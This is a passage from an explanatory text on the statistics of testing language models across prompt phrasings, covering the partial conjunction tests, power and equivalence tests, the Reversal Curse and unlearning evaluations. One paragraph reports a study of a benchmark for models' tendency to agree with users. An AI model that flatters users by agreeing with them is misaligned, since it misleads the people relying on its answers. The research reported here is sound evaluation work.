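The Bonferroni form uses only one p-value at a time. Fisher's form combines all of the N − u + 1 largest:

p = P( χ² ≥ −2 × [ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍ₙ₎] )

where p₍ₙ₎ is the largest p-value and χ² has a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli (2009), in *Selective inference in complex research*, applied it to genes that four separate studies had linked to type 2 diabetes. For one gene, FTO, the studies' p-values were 0.00000002, 0.0000005, 0.017 and 0.25. Combining all four gives a p-value of less than a trillionth, but that supports only the claim that the association exists in at least one study. For u = 3, the test uses just 0.017 and 0.25, which give p = 0.03. For u = 4, p is 0.25. The evidence therefore supports an association in at least three of the four studies.

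Fisher's form can detect more effects than plain counting because it combines the evidence from several moderately small p-values. Dror and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of Mate and Redshift, two programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate scored higher on all seven types of text, with p-values from 0.005 to 0.17, but only two were below 0.05. The Bonferroni form supported an advantage for Mate on at least one type, and Fisher's form supported an advantage on at least five.

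In the invented example, though, Fisher's form does worse. Its p-value for u = 2 is 0.055, so it supports only "at least 1 of these 10". Eight of the nine p-values it combines are unremarkable, and they dilute the evidence from the ninth, which is 0.00009. The Bonferroni form tends to be better when the model does very well with a few phrasings, and Fisher's when the model does slightly better than chance with many.

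### Why shared queries favor the Bonferroni form

Fisher's form assumes that the p-values are independent, but p-values from templates that share queries usually are not. If a model makes the same lucky guesses in all ten templates, Fisher's form counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Dror and colleagues simulated the problem with 100 tests and no real effects. The test statistics for 34 of the tests were independent, those for another 33 had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, and those for the last 33 had a correlation of 0.5. Since the true count was zero, any positive estimate was an overstatement. In 1,000 repetitions, the methods overstated the number this often:

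| Method | Estimates above zero |
|---|---|
| Counting p-values at or below 0.05 | 94.3% |
| Fisher's form | 23.4% |
| Bonferroni form | 4.6% |

The choice also affected real comparisons, including one between two methods for classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Researchers trained each method on one of four product types and tested it on another, which gave 12 combinations, with each set of test reviews appearing in three. Plain counting and Fisher's form both indicated an advantage for the newer method in ten combinations, but the Bonferroni form did so in only six. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the counts were six for plain counting, eight for Fisher's form and two for the Bonferroni form.

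Genetic studies have a similar problem when they share participants. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of combining p-values and finds that only two remain valid under any dependence, the Bonferroni form and the Cauchy combination method. The Cauchy method is only approximately valid and requires each pair of test statistics to be jointly normal.

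Simes' method is a compromise between the Bonferroni and Fisher forms. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) explains that Simes' method is valid under certain kinds of positive dependence. Shared queries often produce positive dependence but can also produce negative dependence, so the Bonferroni form is the safest choice for a crossed design.

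### Naming the phrasings that work

An evaluator who has shown that at least two templates work will want to say which ones. Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure, which is also valid under any dependence:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), the next with α/(N − 2), and so on, where α is the significance level.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold, and name all the phrasings before it.

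With ten templates and α = 0.05, the first three thresholds are 0.0050, 0.0056 and 0.0063. Templates 9 and 10 pass, and template 5 fails with a p-value of 0.32. The probability of wrongly identifying any template as above chance is at most 5%. Holm's procedure always identifies as many phrasings as the Bonferroni form counts, since both compare (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎ with α. Fisher's form doesn't identify which phrasings it counts. For example, Fisher's form supported an advantage for Mate on at least five types of text, but Holm's procedure could identify only one, news magazines.

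The p-values must be one-sided. Dror and colleagues also compared MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, in 23 languages. Using Holm's procedure, they list six languages in which MIMICK did better, but its accuracy was lower in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian), so the p-values were evidently two-sided. The same mistake with phrasings would count a misleading wording, on which the model does significantly worse than chance, as one on which it beats chance.

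Holm's procedure identifies the successful templates but doesn't estimate the model's accuracy with them. An ordinary 95% interval for that accuracy is too narrow, because the templates were selected for their high scores. When Benjamini and colleagues simulated 400,000 estimates, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 94.9% of all the estimates, but for only 6 of the 58 that a significance test had selected.

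They widen the intervals according to how many results the evaluator selects. If the evaluator selects R results out of N, each interval should have a confidence level of 1 − R × 0.05/N, which is 99% for two templates out of ten. The Wilson interval for 32 correct out of 40 then runs from 60% to 91%, compared with 65% to 90% at the ordinary 95% level. With this adjustment, at most 5% of the selected intervals are expected to miss the true value.

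### Weak effects and large values of u

The partial conjunction test often misses real effects. According to *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (Liang, Zhang and Janson, 2024), the standard versions reach their nominal false positive rate only in the case used above to derive the multiplier, where u − 1 effects are real and infinitely strong. In any other case, they are stricter than necessary. If the model guessed independently with all ten templates, the test for u = 2 would reject only about 0.05% of the time, instead of 5%. The paper's less conservative test assumes independent test statistics, so it isn't suitable for templates that share queries.

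Large values of u are especially demanding, and at u = N every p-value must be 0.05 or less. If the scores were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 70% on each of ten templates would reach 26 out of 40 on all of them only about 12% of the time. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model has any ability should not set such a standard. *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) studies how to detect an effect that is equally strong at many sites. As sites are added, the chance of missing the effect falls only slowly if the rule requires a significant result at every site, but exponentially under the best rule that requires one at only a certain number of sites.

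An evaluator may want a separate count for each query, such as the number of phrasings in which the model can name a particular musician's record label. This is possible for open-ended queries, but not for a single two-option query.

With hundreds of queries, the evaluator also has to correct for running a partial conjunction test on each one. Dey and colleagues developed e-Filter for a similar problem in genetics, where researchers test thousands of variants in several overlapping studies. In one simulation with five studies and 10,000 variants, e-Filter detected nearly 20% more real effects than the Bonferroni form while keeping false discoveries within the chosen limit. Three methods that assumed independent studies exceeded the limit when the correlation between studies was moderate or high.

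### Does an average above chance show that success is common?

The claim "at least 2 of these 10" covers only the templates tried. Prevalence is the share of a whole population of phrasings in which the model is above chance. Brain-imaging researchers similarly want to know how many people show an effect, and they often tried to find out with a t-test. They trained a program to tell from each person's brain activity which of two tasks the person was doing, then tested whether its average accuracy across people was above 50%.

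Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2016), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that a significant result does not show that the effect is common. The program is trained separately for each person, so it can use any difference between the tasks, whatever its direction. Its true accuracy for a person is therefore above 50% if there is a difference and exactly 50% otherwise. Measured accuracy can fall below 50% only by luck.

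If no person's true accuracy is below 50%, the average can be 50% only if everyone's true accuracy is 50%. The null hypothesis of the t-test is then that no one shows the effect, so rejecting it shows only that at least one person does. In simulations by Allefeld and colleagues, the t-test was often significant when only a small minority of people had the effect.

The argument applies only partly to phrasings. No one retrains the model for each wording, so its true accuracy can be below chance, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's was on questions that began "Is it not correct that…?" Allefeld and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception in brain imaging, where true accuracy may fall below chance when researchers train a program on one pair of tasks and test it on another. Their argument would apply fully if an evaluator trained a new probe for every phrasing.

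A significant t-test is therefore more informative for phrasings than for brain imaging, because it shows that the phrasings above chance outweigh those below. It still does not show that above-chance phrasings are common. If the evaluator tried 100 templates, and the model guessed with 80 of them and had a true accuracy of 80% with the other 20, t would be about 4, which is highly significant evidence that the average is above chance.

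Allefeld and colleagues recommend testing prevalence directly, using the lowest score. Let m be the lowest of N scores and p(m) the probability that a guesser scores m or higher. To test whether prevalence is at most γ₀, they calculate

p = [ (1 − γ₀) × p(m) + γ₀ ]ᴺ

The expression in brackets is the highest possible probability that a randomly chosen phrasing scores at least m. It assumes that phrasings in which the model is above chance always score at least m, and that the others reach m as often as a guesser would. Phrasings in which the model is below chance would reach m less often than that, so the test remains valid.

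In the invented example, the lowest score is 18 and p(m) is 0.785. Even with γ₀ = 0, the p-value is 0.785¹⁰, or 0.09, so this test can't show that the model is above chance with any phrasing, although it clearly is with templates 9 and 10. One more correct answer with template 4 would have raised the lowest score to 19 and lowered the p-value to 0.02. The test is better suited to a small effect that appears with almost every phrasing. If the model had got at least 21 out of 40 with every template, the evaluator could have concluded that it was above chance with more than half of all templates (p = 0.04). That conclusion requires the scores to be independent, because a guesser that gave the same answers in all ten templates would get at least 21 with every one 44% of the time.

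### Estimating prevalence

Ince et al. (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, start from the number of significant results. If γ is the prevalence and α the false positive rate of each test, a randomly chosen phrasing passes with probability

θ = γ + (1 − γ) × α

Solving for γ when k out of n phrasings pass gives the estimate

γ̂ = (k/n − α) ÷ (1 − α)

For 2 successes out of 10 at the 5% level, this is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.16. Subtracting 0.05 removes the passes expected from guessing.

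To measure uncertainty, Ince et al. start by treating every prevalence from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then update on the results. They report 96% intervals, partly to remind readers that the choice of level is arbitrary. For the ten templates, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.46, so the data are compatible with the model beating chance in anything from almost no phrasings to nearly half of them.

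It may seem strange that the interval includes zero when the partial conjunction test has already shown that at least two templates work. The prevalence method uses only the number of templates that passed, not how easily they passed, and at least 2 of 10 independent tests at the 5% level would pass by luck 8.6% of the time. (Ince et al. give a probability of 0.0012 for two significant results out of five, but that is the probability of three or more. For two or more it is 0.023.)

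A stricter pass mark makes better use of the strong results. If passing required 29 correct answers, the false positive rate would be 0.3%, and templates 9 and 10 would still be the only ones to pass. The estimated prevalence would be 20%, with an interval of about 3% to 50%. Ince et al. suggest plotting the prevalence for a range of pass marks, which avoids choosing one after seeing the scores.

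They estimate the share of phrasings that would pass this particular test because of a real effect. The share in which the model is above chance may be larger. For instance, if the model's true accuracy on a template were 60%, it would reach 26 correct answers out of 40 only 32% of the time, so most such templates would not be counted.

Prevalence can also reveal effects that cancel out in an average. Ince et al. simulated 500 measurements for each of 50 people. The true effects were positive for some people and negative for others, and averaged zero. Individual two-sided tests were significant for 32 of the 50, and the estimated prevalence was 62%. A model tested on ordinary and misleading wordings could produce a similar pattern, but the evaluator would need one-sided tests so that the estimate includes only phrasings in which the model beats chance.

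Shared queries break the assumption that the phrasings' test results are independent. Suppose a model guesses and gives the same answers in all ten templates. About 4% of the time all ten pass, and otherwise none do. When all ten pass, the estimated prevalence is 100%, with an interval from 73% to 100%, although the true prevalence is zero. If the guesses were independent across templates, all ten would almost never pass.

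The evaluator can avoid this by giving each template its own 40 queries, which takes 400 different queries but still only 400 answers. The templates must also be a random sample from a defined population, and ten templates give only a rough estimate. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) calculate in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* that 6 of 10 units, or 22 of 50, must pass before the lower end of the interval reaches 25%. If 20 of 100 templates passed, the estimate would still be 16%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 8% to 25%.

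## What does a failure to beat chance show?

In the invented example, eight of the ten templates fail the exact binomial test, with scores between 18 and 22 out of 40. These failures don't show that the model's true accuracy with those templates is at chance, because a model with above-chance accuracy often fails a test of only 40 queries.

### How often a test misses real knowledge

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when it exists. To calculate it, the evaluator first finds the pass mark, which is 26 for 40 two-option queries and a one-sided 5% test. The power is then the probability of reaching that mark at some assumed accuracy. For 60%, it is

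P(X ≥ 26) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 26 to 40, or about 0.32

A model with a true accuracy of 60% fails this test about two times in three. A model with a true accuracy of 55% passes 13% of the time, and one with 70% passes 81% of the time. If the model's true accuracy were 55% with each of the eight templates that failed, and the scores were independent, all eight would fail about a third of the time.

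A test with too few queries can miss a nontrivial amount of knowledge. A model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest scores 60% on average on two-option queries, and the evaluator needs about 160 queries for an 80% chance of detecting that knowledge. A model that knows a tenth of the answers averages 55%, and the same chance of detection requires more than 600 queries.

Before the test, the evaluator should choose the smallest accuracy that would matter and calculate the test's power at that accuracy. Calculating power from the observed score is uninformative, because a low score always gives low power.

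### Upper limits and equivalence tests

An upper confidence limit shows how much a model could know despite failing to beat chance. For a score of 20 out of 40, the 95% upper limit is 64%, because a model with a true accuracy of 64% would score 20 or lower only 5% of the time. A model that scores exactly at chance could therefore still know about 28% of the answers and guess the rest.

An equivalence test can support the claim that a model's accuracy is close to chance. The evaluator chooses a margin δ in advance and tests two null hypotheses, that accuracy is at least δ above chance and that it is at least δ below. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, they can claim that accuracy is within δ of chance. The lower test is needed because a score far below chance also shows that the answers depend on the question, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the wording "Is it not correct that…?"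 An evaluator who only wants to rule out an advantage of δ or more can use the upper test alone, which gives the same result as checking the upper limit.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies equivalence testing to claims that shrinking a model leaves it nearly unchanged, and points out that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". Less data makes equivalence harder to show, so an equivalence test removes the incentive to run a small evaluation. If a model only guesses, a test needs a little over 600 two-option queries to have an 80% chance of putting the upper limit on its accuracy below 55%. With four-option queries, it needs about 3,000 to have the same chance of putting the limit below 27%.

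Instead of choosing a margin, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest one that the data support. For a score at or above chance, this is

smallest δ = score − chance level + 1.645 × standard error

That study used more than 11,000 paired trials to test whether language models can report on their own computation. With that many trials, even a negligible advantage would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, shows how the two kinds of test can give different results. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the chosen margin of 10.

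Equivalence tests also separate non-significant results that are inconclusive from those that show an effect is close to zero. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) studies a benchmark for models' tendency to agree with users. In multiple choice, the effect of position on one version of Qwen3-4B was −7.8 points. The data could only show that it was within 15.2 points of zero, so the study calls it "unresolved". In free-form answers, the effect on another version of the model was 0.7 points and passed the equivalence test with a margin of 4.5 points, which makes it a confirmed null result.

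An upper limit on the model's accuracy needs the same correction for shared queries as a test against chance. The first eight templates in the invented example gave 160 correct answers out of 320. If all the answers were independent, the upper limit would be 54.6%. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same query, it rises to 57.1%, so ignoring the correlation would overstate the evidence that the model is ignorant. Both limits are somewhat too low, because the evaluator picked these templates for their low scores.

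A model with a small average advantage over chance may still have a large one in some phrasing. To claim that no phrasing tried gives an accuracy above 60%, the evaluator needs an upper confidence limit below 60% for every phrasing. These limits need no correction for the number of phrasings. If the claim is false, some phrasing has a true accuracy above 60%, and that phrasing has at most a 5% chance of producing an upper limit below 60%.

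### The Reversal Curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported a well-known failure to beat chance. They trained GPT-3 models of four sizes on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts, each in 30 wordings, always had the name first, and another 30 always had the description first. A third set appeared in both orders so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible.

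The researchers then tested each fact with ten new prompts. When the prompts followed the same order as the training data, the largest model correctly completed 50.0% of the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first ones. In the reverse order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. Picking one of 30 names at random would score 3.3%.

When a statement was in the prompt, the models could reverse it with 97–100% accuracy, so the failure concerned facts they had to retrieve from their training, not logic.

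Thirty facts are a small sample, however many prompts the researchers used for each. If a model retrieves none of the 30, the upper limit on the share of similar facts it can retrieve is 9.5%. Berglund and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smallest model with 100 facts. It again scored 0.0%, which lowers the limit to 3.0%.

A model might still give the correct name a higher probability than other names without ever producing it. To check this, the researchers measured the log-probability of the correct name for each name-first fact, after each of the ten prompts containing the description. They averaged the ten values and did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name, which gave 30 pairs of averages. A paired t-test compared the means, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the whole distributions.

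They did this for 12 trained models, three of each size. None of the 24 p-values was below 0.05. The lowest was 0.07, for one of the 11 models that gave the *wrong* names a higher probability.

The tests alone do not establish Berglund and colleagues' conclusion that the probability of the correct answer "will not be higher than for a random name". In the one run that favored the correct names, the average difference was 0.28 and the p-value was 0.62, which corresponds to a t of about 0.50. The standard error was therefore 0.28/0.50 = 0.56, and the 95% upper limit is 0.28 + 1.70 × 0.56 = 1.23 on a logarithmic scale, so the correct name could be e^1.23, or 3.4, times as likely as a wrong one. For the other two runs of the largest model, the same calculation gives limits of about 3 and 7 times. With a standard error of 0.56, the t-test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if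 the correct name were about five times as likely as a wrong one.

The choice of wrong names may also have hidden a small effect, because they came from the training data, which included names that the models had learned to produce after a description. A better control is to keep the name and change the description. Berglund and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment that trained Llama 7B on a single fact, and the name was no easier to predict after the correct description than after unrelated ones.

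Averaging over the prompts could also hide an effect. Suppose one of the ten prompts made the correct name 20 times as likely and the others had no effect. The average log-probability would rise by only ln(20)/10 = 0.3, about half the standard error, and the t-test would almost always miss it. Prompts that made the correct name more likely could also cancel out prompts that made it less likely. But averaging can't explain the exact-match result, since a single prompt that reliably produced the correct names would have raised that score to 10%.

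The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these models would not give the reversed answer to prompts like the ten tried, but weaker evidence that training had left no trace of the reversed fact. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is hard to prove, because there could always be a setting they had not tried.

### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of them, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked to name a child of each parent it had identified, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

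The 33% figure is generous because the researchers counted a question as answered correctly if any of ten attempts was correct. All ten were sampled from the same prompt at a temperature of 1, so the wording did not vary. The researchers allowed repeated attempts because GPT-4 might name the celebrity's brother or sister, which would also be a correct answer.

The two percentages also have different denominators. The 79% is out of all the parents, while the 33% is out of only the 1,573 parent–child pairs that GPT-4 got right in the other direction. GPT-4 succeeded in both directions for about 26% of all the parents.

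This result shows a difference between two ways of asking, not a failure to beat chance. The evidence is also less direct than in the first experiment, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid discussing private individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming parents than at naming children.

### What later studies of the curse found

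The format of the question mattered greatly. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six open-weight models on the same kind of invented facts. Each model learned some facts with the name first and others with the description first. When asked for the name that matched a description, the models produced only 0.3–3.9% of the words in the correct names for the name-first facts. When the question listed four names, they chose correctly 65–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

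The pattern was the opposite for the description-first facts. The same models produced 85–94% of the correct words in free answers but scored only 22–31% in multiple choice. An evaluator who used only one format would have concluded that the models had learned nothing from one of the two sets of facts.

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the recalled facts began with a name. For a name-first fact, a model can go through the listed names and recall each description, which is the direction it learned. The models can therefore succeed at multiple choice even if they really cannot go from description to name. Picking the name that appeared near the description in training would have worked equally well for the description-first facts, so this simpler strategy does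 not explain both results.

Other work suggests that ordinary training on facts in one direction teaches a model nothing about the reverse direction. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a much simplified one-layer model mathematically in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. After the model is trained on facts in one direction, its score for the correct reversed answer exactly equals its scores for the other candidates. This result supports Berglund and colleagues' stronger conclusion better than 24 non-significant p-values can, though real models are far more complicated.

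In the same study, adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. Berglund and colleagues had tried several changes to the training, including more paraphrases and larger models. None had helped, but this did not show that every change would fail.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) also found reverse accuracy near 0% after ordinary training. Training the models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4% for BERT, an older type of model. When the hidden parts never included the name the test would ask for, accuracy fell back to 0%. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts.

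Reasoning closes much of the remaining gap in current models. Calderon and colleagues found that letting GPT-5 reason reduced the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps partly because the model generates related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve. A failure without reasoning is therefore weak evidence about what a model can recall with reasoning.

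Calderon and colleagues concluded from their 104 non-significant tests of wording that "Phrasing is not a factor". An upper limit on the difference between the two styles of wording would have shown how large an effect the tests could have missed.

### Knowledge that researchers have tried to remove

Unlearning is meant to leave a model unable to beat chance, so its evaluators have to show that knowledge is absent. They can't show this by asking each question in only one wording, even if they ask many questions. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for removing knowledge of ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked each question in its original wording, in nine paraphrases, and in paraphrases that followed three unrelated questions with their answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every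 time.

| Unlearning method | Correct in the original wording | Correct in at least one paraphrase | Correct in at least one paraphrase, with or without the added questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 42.0% | 50.4% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 11.5% | 22.1% |

GradDiff trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving other text. It seemed to work perfectly in the original wording, where the model gave 0% of the unwanted answers. The percentages imply about 130 questions, so the upper confidence limit on that rate was only about 2.3%. Yet other versions of the questions drew out more than a fifth of the answers. Asking more questions in the original wording would have made the 0% more precise without revealing this.

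A similar calculation shows how little a few failed phrasings say about the rest. Suppose an evaluator draws N phrasings of one question at random from a large collection and none produces the answer. The 95% upper limit on the share of phrasings that would produce it is

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is 95% for one phrasing, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. Even 5% may be too many if the answer is dangerous.

Counting a fact as remembered if the model answers any version of the question correctly also lets marking errors add up. If the marker wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect answers at random, 18 versions of each question would make 17% of forgotten facts seem remembered. Lucky guesses are less likely when the answers are specific names and dates. Many questions in an existing benchmark could be answered "yes" or "no", so Singh and colleagues also wrote 100 open-ended questions on obscure historical topics,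 such as the Cod Wars.

The best baseline is a model that never learned the facts. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, could create one by training models on texts that included invented authors, and training matching models without the facts to be removed. If p is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, then

remaining access = (p after unlearning − p never learned) ÷ (p before unlearning − p never learned)

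A value of 0 means that the model is like one that never learned the fact, and 1 means that unlearning had no effect. A negative value is also a sign that the model retains some trace of the fact, because it gives the correct answer less often than a model that never learned it would. GradDiff produced negative values on average when the researchers tested it in languages other than the one used for unlearning.

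Small changes in wording affected the probability of an answer after unlearning. One model gave an author's name a probability of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku", but 0.621 when the prompt used "What is the full name" and put the birth date before the city. Changing the script had a much larger effect. Unlearning with Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet reduced the probability of one answer from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question appeared in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

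A model may also fail because unlearning has damaged it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that a wrong multiple-choice answer can mean that the knowledge is gone, that only the model's ranking of the options has changed, or that the model can no longer write coherent text. The evaluator therefore needs control questions that the model should still answer correctly. In Singh and colleagues' historical test, one method reduced accuracy to 0% on both the removed facts and the related facts that the model was supposed to keep. Their own method, JensUn, also reached 0% on the removed facts, but accuracy on the related facts fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%.

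A model's failure in every phrasing tried does not show that it has lost the knowledge. After GradDiff, only 2% of the historical facts were extractable with any of 15 paraphrases, with or without added questions. Singh and colleagues then trained the model on 200 general-knowledge questions that did not overlap with those facts, and 51% became extractable. After JensUn, the same training raised the figure from 0% to 3%, but training on questions about related events raised it to 23%. When the researchers ran JensUn for twice as long, neither kind of training raised the figure above 3%.
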